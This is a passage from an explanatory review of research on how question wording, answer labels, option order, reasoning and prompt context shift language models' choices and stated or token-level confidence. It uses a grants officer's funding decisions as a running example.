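The hedging width $s$ determines whether the officer could notice the problem by repeating one form. If $s$ were 1 instead of 0.1, the first row would be 62% and 43%, with entropies of 0.96 and 0.98 bits. The pull would be just as large in units of stance, but she could tell from either form alone that the model was undecided. The fitted values of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the configurations, although every configuration ran at temperature 1. Huang checked in two open models that $s$ was not just the temperature. The sampled answers matched the token probabilities at a temperature close to 1, while $s$ was about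 0.3 and roughly halved when the models reasoned.

The formula also shows why a small average pull can be misleading. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both had totals near zero in the usual test. Nearly every dilemma was close to a tie for GPT-5.4 mini, so a large pull would have been visible, but only three dilemmas were close for Gemini 3 Flash, so a pull had little chance to affect its answers. The fit suggests that Gemini has a pull towards "no", partly offset by one towards the first-listed answer.

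Huang tested the formula by using Haiku 4.5's fitted $m$ and $s$ to predict its average pulls on ten new dilemmas, before decoding any of the yes-or-no answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position pull was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32, though the old average would have predicted it better than the formula did. The predictions for single dilemmas were much worse, with correlations of only 0.20 and 0.39. The formula describes the general pattern well, but it isn't accurate enough to correct the answer to one question.

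The stance itself may be the weakest part of the analysis, because a rating is also a question format. The stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent rating questions, while yes-or-no pulls were as large as 0.91, so the ratings were steadier. But a bias shared by all the rating questions wouldn't show up as variation between them. The fit also assumes that reversing a question shifts the stance by equal amounts in opposite directions. The 1.35 million calls give precise estimates of each model's answers, but they cover only 18 dilemmas, some of which are two versions of one story. The stories are well established, so the models may have seen them in training.

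### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering reduced many of the effects of question form, but not all. The table compares each model's results without reasoning to its results at the highest reasoning setting Huang tested.

| Model and measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, usual test | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, usual test | −0.74 | −0.42 |
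| Claude Opus 5, usual test | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, position | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, word | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, usual test | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, usual test | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, verdict | +0.42 | +0.22 |

In Sonnet 4.6, the position pull nearly disappeared, but the word pull remained. In Luna, only the verdict effect shrank, so the usual test would have missed the improvement. GPT-5.4 mini did worse with reasoning than without it, and its pull was even larger at a low reasoning setting (+0.19).

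At its highest setting, Sonnet 4.6 often wrapped its answer in emphasis marks, so the strict reading rules could decode only 65% of its replies, though a looser reading gave the same pattern. Huang also collected these replies about two weeks after the ones without reasoning. In a separate check, an order effect in Sonnet 4.6 had roughly halved between June and August, although the model's name stayed the same. Part of the drop in the position pull may therefore reflect a change in Anthropic's service.

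A model may not reason even when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of its calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. Researchers who report only the requested setting could wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect on the pulls.

Even where reasoning helps, it may leave the answers to close questions as contradictory as before. With reasoning, Haiku 4.5's fitted word pull $m$ fell from 0.42 to 0.17, so a smaller range of dilemmas produced opposite answers. But $s$ also fell, from 0.38 to 0.14. At an exact tie, support depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $s$, which hardly changed. The formula gives support of 25% and 75% in the two forms without reasoning, and 23% and 77% with it. The fit with reasoning is less reliable because many of the answers were close to 0% or 100%.

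### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the words "yes", "no", "A" and "B" themselves bias a model's choice, one remedy is to stop asking for them. Huang also asked the models to state in their own words what they would do, and had two other models, one Claude and one GPT, classify each reply as favouring one course of action, favouring the other, or committing to neither.

Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 configurations, and both judge models found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. The judges gave the same label to 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to a course, so the judges never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Swapping the order of the judges' answer options also reversed none of their decisions.

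This agreement shows that the judges could read the replies reliably. It doesn't show that the decisions were free of format effects, since two judges would agree equally well about a decision that the prompt had influenced. Comparing the methods gives better evidence. Across the dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with both the rated stance and the stance $z$ from the balanced yes-or-no questions. The three methods put the dilemmas in much the same order. A correlation can't show whether they also agree on where the tie lies, which decides the answer for dilemmas near it.

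The high rate of clear decisions is also weak evidence of firm preferences, because one of the prompts began "You must decide". That wording, like a forced choice between A and B, gave the model little room to express indifference. The officer could still measure uncertainty by calculating the semantic entropy of many free-text replies, but she would have to pay for a second model to sort them.

### Where the pulls might come from

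Huang's experiments measure a model's answers, so they don't show what inside the model produces a pull. One possible cause is an *answer prior*, a preference for a word that the model has before it processes any content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme preferences of this kind in current models answering yes-or-no questions, including reasoning models, with some favouring "yes" and others "no".

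An answer prior would produce exactly the pattern in Huang's formula. The formula implies that the odds of an answer that supports A are

$$\frac{p_\pm}{1-p_\pm} = e^{\theta/s}\, e^{\pm m/s}$$

so the pull multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor in every dilemma. With $m = 0.4$ and $s = 0.1$, the factor is $e^4$, or about 55. That is enough to reverse a weak preference but makes little difference to odds of thousands to one. A researcher could estimate the factor by sending the question with its content blanked out, and then divide it out of the real answers. The good fit makes a prior plausible without proving it, since other causes could shift the odds in the same way.

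Another possible cause is weak *binding* between a label and the option it stands for. To answer "B" correctly, a model has to keep track of what B means in the prompt. If it does this poorly, a preference for the label itself could decide the answer. Opus 5 without reasoning leaned towards the letter B by 0.32, whether B meant yes or no, but had almost no lean between the labels 1 and 2. Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "I do not" by 0.60, although half of the questions defined that phrase to mean yes. The Sonnet 4.5 figure comes from only nine dilemmas, because the others had too few readable replies.

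These results show that labels can affect a model's answer independently of the options they stand for. Weak binding between labels and options is one conjectured reason. But a model could track the meaning of B perfectly, still have a prior in favour of the letter, and give the same answers. Telling the two explanations apart would probably require looking at the computations inside an open model.

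### Different words for the same answer

The wording of an answer can also matter because a model divides its probability among all possible texts. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water, with options that include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A model that hasn't seen the options may put most of its probability on "Bathtub". That is a sensible answer, but it takes probability away from "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" could score higher when a researcher compares only the listed options. Holtzman and colleagues call this effect *surface form competition*.

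"Surface Form Competition" corrects for competition between different wordings of the same answer by dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question, which removes the disadvantage of rare phrases. This made GPT-2 and GPT-3 more accurate on most of the question sets tested. The improvement doesn't prove that competition caused the errors, because the correction also removes other preferences for particular words.

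Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between different wordings of the same answer can change which option wins. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55, "Puddle" has 0.35, and all other texts share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of those texts meant "Puddle", its total would be only 0.45. Competition can reverse the result only if the total probability of texts outside the answer options is at least as large as the gap between the top two options.

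In their experiments, listing the options in the prompt usually ruled this out. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. Competition is therefore an unlikely explanation for the differences in Huang's study, where every yes-or-no question listed its answers.

Leaving out tokens can change the measured uncertainty even when it can't change which answer is most likely. In the earlier token example, 5% of the probability went to tokens other than A and B, and leaving them out gave an entropy of 0.72 bits. The entropy would be 0.70 bits if all of those tokens meant A, and 0.80 bits if they all meant B.

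Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that concentrating probability on the listed options didn't always improve the answers. For some models trained only to predict text, such as OPT 30B, listing the options greatly reduced accuracy. A high total probability for A and B shows that the model is replying in the requested format, but it is little evidence that the model chose well.

### Shortcuts in comparisons

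A change of format can also change how a model reaches its answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models (1 to 32 billion parameters) to compare the sizes of two things, such as the lengths of two rivers. They also asked for each river's length separately. If the models had compared the lengths they gave, the two kinds of answer would have agreed.

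A model's comparisons often disagreed with the numbers it gave for each item separately. Ordering each pair by those numbers gave more correct answers than asking the model to compare the two items. The smallest models were barely better than chance at comparing. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their poor comparisons.

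Lehmann and colleagues looked for three cues that a model might use instead of the numbers: which item came first, which was more famous, and which was more closely associated with words such as "longest". Famous rivers tend to be long, so a model that picks the more famous river can often be right without using the lengths. The researchers therefore selected pairs in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues.

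Order had the strongest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Fame raised the chance of a right answer by about 10% to 25% and word association by 5% to 15%. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these cues predicted their choices better than their own numbers did. The largest models followed their numbers more, especially when the numbers were accurate. Models of all sizes used their numbers more consistently when they wrote out their reasoning first.

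The effect of order is well established, because the researchers swapped the two items and left everything else the same. The evidence for the other cues is weaker. The researchers couldn't change how famous a river is, for example, so something related to fame could be the real cause. The pattern still offers a reason why separate judgments and comparisons conflict. A question about one river calls for a fact, but a model can compare two rivers using only a rough cue.

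Cues may matter more when a question has no right answer. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* tested 29 features of numbers, names and invented cities that might sway a model's choice on such questions. Five models chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time and tended to prefer names that were popular for babies in 2020. Small changes in the question's wording strengthened some of these preferences and weakened others, usually for no obvious reason.

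The same thing may happen with funding applications, but this is a conjecture, because these items were only a word or a number long and an application gives the model much more to judge. If two applications are close on their merits, the model might still favour the dental clinic because it resembles projects that often win grants. The officer could check for this by asking the model to rate both applications on the same few criteria before it compares them. If its choice then changes, the original comparison probably relied on something other than those criteria.

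## Does the confidence a model states depend on how it is asked?

The grants officer can also ask a model to rate its confidence in an answer. Suppose it recommends application A over B and adds "Confidence: 90%". This number is its *stated confidence*. The model generates it as text, like the rest of the reply, so it may not match the probabilities behind the recommendation. The same answer could have a token confidence of 99% and appear in only 70 of 100 fresh runs, giving her three different measures of confidence in it.

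### Two ways to score confidence

If questions have correct answers, a researcher can compare each reading with accuracy. *Calibration* is agreement between the two: answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

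where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

A second measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Cox and colleagues used the same idea in their tests of paraphrasing when they checked how often wrong answers had higher uncertainty than right ones.

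Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right:

| Reading | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agreement across samples | 90% | 80% | 0.31 | 1 |

Stated confidence is perfectly calibrated here, but it can't help anyone find the errors because every answer has the same score. Checking the three answers with the lowest agreement would catch every mistake, even though agreement is badly calibrated. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than identical scores. A researcher with an answer key could relabel 90% agreement as 100% and 80% as 0%, but no relabelling can separate answers that share one score.

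*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern in small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE after calibration (0.037) than agreement among ten samples (0.070). But agreement had twice the *resolution*, a measure of how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, much as a forecaster could have a low ECE by giving the average chance of rain every day.

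Without such an adjustment, stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from three open models that reason before answering. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also mostly came with high scores. Training one of the models with a reward for calibrated confidence lowered its ECE but didn't improve its AUROC.

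### Changing the scale or the wording

Part of the clustering comes from the numbers models tend to use. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. For each model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

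In every model, confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones modestly better than confidence on the usual scale. On a measure where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information about correctness, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and separated right answers from wrong ones worst.

When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the confidence scale from 0 to 60, the models still gave numbers near the top. The same number means something different on the new scale, because 90 is 90% of the way from 0 to 100 but only 75% of the way from 60 to 100.

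Changing only the wording seems to matter less. In the August 2026 revision of *Look It Up* (2025), Kale used two equivalent wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence, from 0 to 1, on 100 factual questions. The scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model and whether it could search the web.

A high correlation means that the scores rise and fall together, but one set can still be higher than the other. Suppose one wording gives confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for four of the officer's decisions, and another gives 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The correlation is exactly 1, but if she reviews every decision below 80%, she reviews two under the first wording and none under the second. Kale did not report whether the average level changed.

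*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. When the researchers phrased the question differently and asked for a percentage, the models were still overconfident, and four of the five shifted by less than 10 points. Wording alone therefore can't explain the overconfidence, but a shift of several points could move a decision across the officer's threshold.

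Letting a model search the web can also worsen its calibration. When Kale gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 web search, its accuracy rose from 73% to 87%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) worsened from 0.08 to 0.21. GPT-5 also became more accurate but less well calibrated.

Larger changes in how a model is asked for its confidence can produce scores that barely agree. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The pairwise correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

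The third form was a kind of bet, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer, but the models passed in 27% of the replies that stated a confidence of 90% or more.

These models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Nearly nine in ten of their numerical scores were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate. Kale tested much stronger models and used the same scale in both wordings. The two studies' results may differ because of the models, the forms of the request, or both.

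### The same answer after a different prompt

Studies disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better. Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the result can depend on where researchers read the token confidence. They ran five open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on four sets of factual questions, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model gave a short guess and the probability that its guess was correct.

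Kim and Kang then kept the question, the guess, the stated probability and the judgment of whether the guess was right, and changed only the text in front of the guess when they measured its token confidence. They placed the guess after each text and had the model calculate the probability of every token in the guess, without generating anything new. They took the geometric mean of these probabilities to correct for the length of the guess.

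| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.15 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.19 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Original request for a guess and a probability, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.73 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence never changed, so its ECE stayed at 0.433 and its AUROC at 0.702. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence measured after the plain question, but worse than token confidence measured after the original request. Moving from the first text to the third raised the AUROC of token confidence in all 20 combinations. Simply rescaling the scores couldn't do this, because AUROC depends only on their order.

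The gap in AUROC between stated and token confidence shifted by 0.189 on average, which is more than the gap's average size after the plain question (0.145). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the measure with the higher AUROC changed and both results were statistically clear.

The average ECE of token confidence is nearly the same for the first and third texts because large changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Within each combination, the gap in ECE between stated and token confidence shifted by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its average size after the plain question (0.304). Token confidence was usually too low after the plain question and always too high after the original request.

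Which text gave better calibration therefore depended on the model's accuracy. If every answer had the mean token confidence from the table, a model that was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of 0.65 after the plain question and 0.07 after the original request. A model that was right 30% of the time would have an ECE of 0.15 after the plain question and 0.43 after the original request.

Kim and Kang also changed the prompt in steps. Moving "Answer:" into the reply had little effect. Telling the model to give only a short guess changed AUROC the most, and also asking for a probability didn't improve AUROC. The short-guess instruction plausibly matters because a model without it tends to answer in a full sentence. The low probability of a bare "Edinburgh" would then reflect the model's usual style as well as any doubt about the answer.

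Other measurement choices mattered too. The table shows how much each one shifted the gap between stated and token confidence on average, with token confidence read after the plain question except where the text itself changed:

| Choice | Shift in ECE gap | Shift in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Rule for marking an answer correct | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| How to combine token probabilities | 0.054 | 0.070 |
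| Method of estimating ECE | At most 0.027 | Not applicable |

The effect of the prompt was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models chose a lettered option. The AUROC gap shifted by only 0.043 on average, and which measure did better never changed. In that test, even the simpler prompt told the model to reply with just a letter, as the officer does when she asks "A or B?". The prompt may therefore affect her compare question less than a request for a free answer, though one of the five models still had large shifts in ECE.

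Kim and Kang's results show that a token confidence threshold set for one prompt may not suit another. The same answers had an average token confidence of 15% after one text and 73% after another, so a rule that sent every answer below 50% to a person would select very different numbers of cases after each. They didn't test closed models or answers given after reasoning.

### Does confidence respond to the answer?

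Stated confidence could stay the same under rewording because the model has a steady judgment of its answer, or because the number hardly depends on the answer at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, used three measures to tell these cases apart. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence in 11 models. These are the results for stated confidence on two of their four question sets:

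| Measure | What changes | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Wording of the instruction | 0.98–0.99 |
| Stability | Wording of the answer, with the same meaning | 0.98–1.00 |
| Sensitivity | Meaning of the answer | 0.03–0.07 |

Robustness and stability are each 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence, so a score of 0.98 means confidence typically varied by about 2 percentage points. Sensitivity measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. Stated confidence hardly changed when the model gave a different answer. Token confidence was more sensitive, at 0.17 to 0.20, but less robust and stable.

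Calibration alone can miss this problem, as a simulation by Xia and colleagues shows. They gave each question a difficulty and set confidence to the chance of answering that question correctly, whatever the answer was. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although its sensitivity was 0. It separated right answers from wrong ones because most right answers came from easy questions. But it couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both always got the same confidence.

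Kim and Kang found similar weaknesses when they supplied an answer and asked the model only for its confidence. A correct answer got 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the correct answer got less in 22%. On one question set, replacing a less common form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice as much as being correct did.

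The effect of spelling seems to conflict with Xia and colleagues' high stability scores, but they compared equivalent answers that a model had generated. Those answers were probably worded more alike than the forms Kim and Kang supplied.

### Rating its own answer

Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model appears to be rating. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took multiple-choice questions with four options and asked for confidence in each option in turn. They showed the option either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The table gives the extra confidence, in percentage points, when the same option appeared as the model's own:

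| How they measured confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

Since only one option can be correct, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Showing an answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

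The model hadn't chosen most of these "own" answers, because the researchers put every option in its reply. So the experiment measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model, not the effect of the model having worked it out. The prompts also differed slightly, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Kim and Kang found a smaller bias toward a model's own answers without any attribution. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's.

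Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, because this lowered the ECE. But with four options, three quarters of the answers are wrong, so almost any general drop in overconfident scores would lower the ECE, even if the model were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence and ECE were also lower on free-answer questions when the answer appeared as the user's.

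The officer could try this by pasting the model's recommendation into a new conversation as a colleague's opinion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with correct answers, so the effect on a choice between two good projects is unknown.

### Comparing confidence instead of scoring it

The officer can ask for a confidence score for one decision (direct), ask which of two decisions the model is more confident in (compare), or ask it to rank several decisions by confidence (rank). She can also build the ranking from many comparisons, as Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) did in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*.

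They showed a model two questions with its own answers to them and asked, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" They compared each question with up to 15 others and turned the choices into scores with Bradley–Terry or one of two rating systems used for games, *Elo* and *TrueSkill*. Elo raises a question's rating each time the model chooses it, by more if the choice was unexpected. TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

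The test covered five models from 2023 and 2024 and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each method's score was the accuracy of its most confident answers, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. Comparisons beat direct confidence scores by 3.5 percentage points on average, and beat a method that combined 15 repeated answers and their stated confidences by 1.7 points.

Comparisons improved on direct scores most for Llama 3.1 405B, by 6.1 points, and by only 1.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude, comparisons were very slightly worse than combining repeated answers. Comparisons probably help because direct scores often tie. In earlier work that Shrivastava and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers. A comparison can separate two answers that both got 0.9, as GPT-5's comparisons did for responses with tied scores.

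GPT-4o also did worse when it judged which question was harder without seeing its answers. Its result fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for direct scores. So the comparisons made with the answers visible did more than pick out difficult questions.

Relative confidence can't give the probability that a particular answer is right. Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the final scores so that the least certain answer got 0 and the most certain got 1. The scores would therefore run from 0 to 1 whether the answers were all right or all wrong. Adding a harder question to the set could also raise other answers' scores without changing the answers themselves. Turning these scores into probabilities requires an answer key for at least some of the questions.

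The officer could use relative confidence to decide which of the model's funding decisions to review first, but not how many need review. She would also have to ask about each pair in both orders, because a model can contradict itself with high confidence when it compares two options. Shrivastava and colleagues built their confidence rankings only from pairwise comparisons, so their results don't show how well a single rank question about confidence would work.

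### What can be checked without a correct answer?

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so the officer can't measure it for the foundation's choices, which have no answer key. She could compare the model's choices with a panel's votes, but that would only test how well the model's confidence predicts the panel's choice, not whether the choice is right.

She can still check whether the confidences are consistent with each other. If the model states 85% confidence that A is the better choice and, in a separate conversation, 60% that B is, the total of 145% is too high, whatever the right decision is. This is the same check as adding up the confidences in four mutually exclusive options. If she allows "equally good" as a third possibility, all three confidences should add up to 100%.

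Xia and colleagues' three measures don't need correct answers either. The officer could reword the request, then reword the recommendation, and then replace A with B in the recommendation. Confidence should stay about the same after the first two changes and usually change after the third, unless the model rates the two applications equally. The third measure, sensitivity, counts a change in either direction, so she should also check that the option the model chooses more often gets the higher confidence.

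Researchers can also compare stated confidence with agreement across samples. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did this for phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely". They sampled more replies to each question and measured how often these were consistent with the original statement. They then averaged the agreement for each phrase over some of the questions and used that average to predict agreement on the rest.

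Across 13 models, the average error was 8 to 16 percentage points within the same set of questions and 12 to 29 points between different sets. "Likely" could therefore indicate different levels of agreement in different tasks. Most models appeared to keep phrases like "likely" in much the same order across tasks, but this was partly because statements without such a phrase counted as a separate category. When Liu and Cohan left that category out, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

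Stated confidence can differ from agreement without being wrong. If the model states 90% confidence in A but chooses A in only 60 of 100 fresh runs, the 90% poorly predicts its next choice, but the model wasn't asked to predict that. The officer could ask, "If you answered this question 100 times, how often would you choose A?" She can then compare the prediction with how often the model chooses A in repeated runs. This lets her measure the calibration of such predictions even though the funding decision has no known correct answer.

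## Which answers should be distrusted, and how should uncertainty be reported?

The grants officer has no answer key for the foundation's choices, so she needs another sign that an answer is unreliable. Entropy is the obvious candidate. Researchers have tested it on questions with known answers. They have also tested whether it predicts which decisions change when someone rewrites the input or argues with the model.

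### Does a wider spread mean more errors?

In the student workshop paper *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to two GPT and two Claude models, for 520 combinations of prompt and model. They ran each combination five times with identical wording at temperature 0.7 and took the most common answer as the model's answer.

| Five answers to the same prompt | Cases | Wrong |
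|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Any disagreement among the answers was a strong sign of error. Keeping only the unanimous answers would raise accuracy from 80.6% to 90.5% but leave 19% of the cases unanswered. It would also keep 40 of the 101 errors, because those answers were unanimous.

The AUROC for using entropy to detect errors, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, 0.68 for school mathematics and 0.96 for prompts that set a formal rule, such as returning valid JSON. The 0.96 overstates how useful entropy is, because the recorded "answer" for those prompts was whether the reply obeyed the rule. The entropy therefore came from the same test that defined a right answer, and anyone who can run that test can find the failures without entropy.

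Arana and colleagues also found that their measure did about as well as semantic entropy, but they grouped replies by final answer, which made the two calculations almost identical. So the result doesn't show that grouping by meaning is unnecessary for free-text replies.

Entropy may work better in some subjects than in others. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, measured the token entropy of short answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors:

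| Model | Biology | Mathematics | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The paper concludes that entropy predicts errors when a question depends on knowledge, but not when it depends on reasoning. The table only partly supports this. Entropy predicted Qwen 72B's errors in mathematics as well as it predicted Phi-4's in biology, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the subject. Phi-4's lowest score was in law (0.50), not mathematics. When another model sorted the questions by whether they required reasoning, Phi-4's scores hardly differed, at 0.59 for questions that didn't require it and 0.56 for those that did.

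*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Token entropy reached 0.71 on school mathematics problems but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But response length alone reached 0.85 on the mathematics problems, so entropy may have mostly reflected how hard each problem was.

For models that reason before answering, uncertainty also predicted errors best in mathematics. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. With eight samples, agreement on the most common answer had an average AUROC of 0.79 in mathematics, 0.76 in science and engineering, and 0.71 in the humanities. The lowest scores were in law and history, at 0.67 each. With only two samples, the average of this agreement and the model's stated confidence scored higher in all three areas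 (0.84, 0.80 and 0.75) than either agreement alone or stated confidence alone (0.81, 0.78 and 0.73) did with eight.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculated the entropy over eight sampled answers and the entropy of the answer tokens for the same models. Entropy over sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 in every model. The AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the question set. A report that gives only "entropy" could mean either measure, and only entropy over sampled answers was reliable.

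AUROC also has a ceiling that depends on the number of options, which matters for comparisons between formats. A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so no measure based on the model's own output can separate them. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is $a$ and a guess is right with probability $c$, it knows a share $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers, and Althoubi gives the highest possible AUROC as

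$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the maximum AUROC is 0.88 with two options and 0.99 with ten. An AUROC of 0.85 would therefore be close to the maximum for a compare question but well below it for a question with ten options.

### Which decisions change when the input is rewritten?

A researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to check whether a decision changes, so this evidence is closer to the foundation's situation. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, compared three language models with four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of generating text. One task was to classify rows of data, such as whether a person would donate blood again. They sent each request twice in its original form, then rewrote it without removing any information, for example by shuffling the columns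 or turning the row into sentences.

The table shows the share of row classifications that changed. The last column covers only the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident.

| Model | Same request again | Options reversed | Any of six table rewrites | Any table rewrite, most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7% | 5.9% | 33.8% | 0.9% |
| Kev-27B | 0.6% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 3.1% |
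| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0% | 22.7% | 39.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3% | 13.7% | 42.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 26.8% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

For the decision models, a low probability was a good warning that a rewrite might change the decision. In the quarter of decisions where Jev was least confident, 78% changed under at least one rewrite. Zhang and colleagues explain that a small shift in the odds changes only decisions that are already close to a tie, which matches Huang's explanation for yes-or-no questions.

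The other columns can't be interpreted without the column for identical requests, which measures how often decisions change at random. GPT-6 Luna, run at temperature 1, changed 13.3% of its decisions on identical requests. Over six rewrites, random changes at that rate could affect up to 57.5% of rows, so the 42.8% of rows that changed can't be attributed to rewriting.

GPT-6 Luna Decisions has the opposite problem. Repeating a question doesn't reveal its uncertainty, because it made the same decision whenever it got the same request again. But reversing the order of the options changed 22.7% of its classifications, nearly always to the option now listed first. Among classifications where it had given its choice a probability of at least 0.8, 14% changed.

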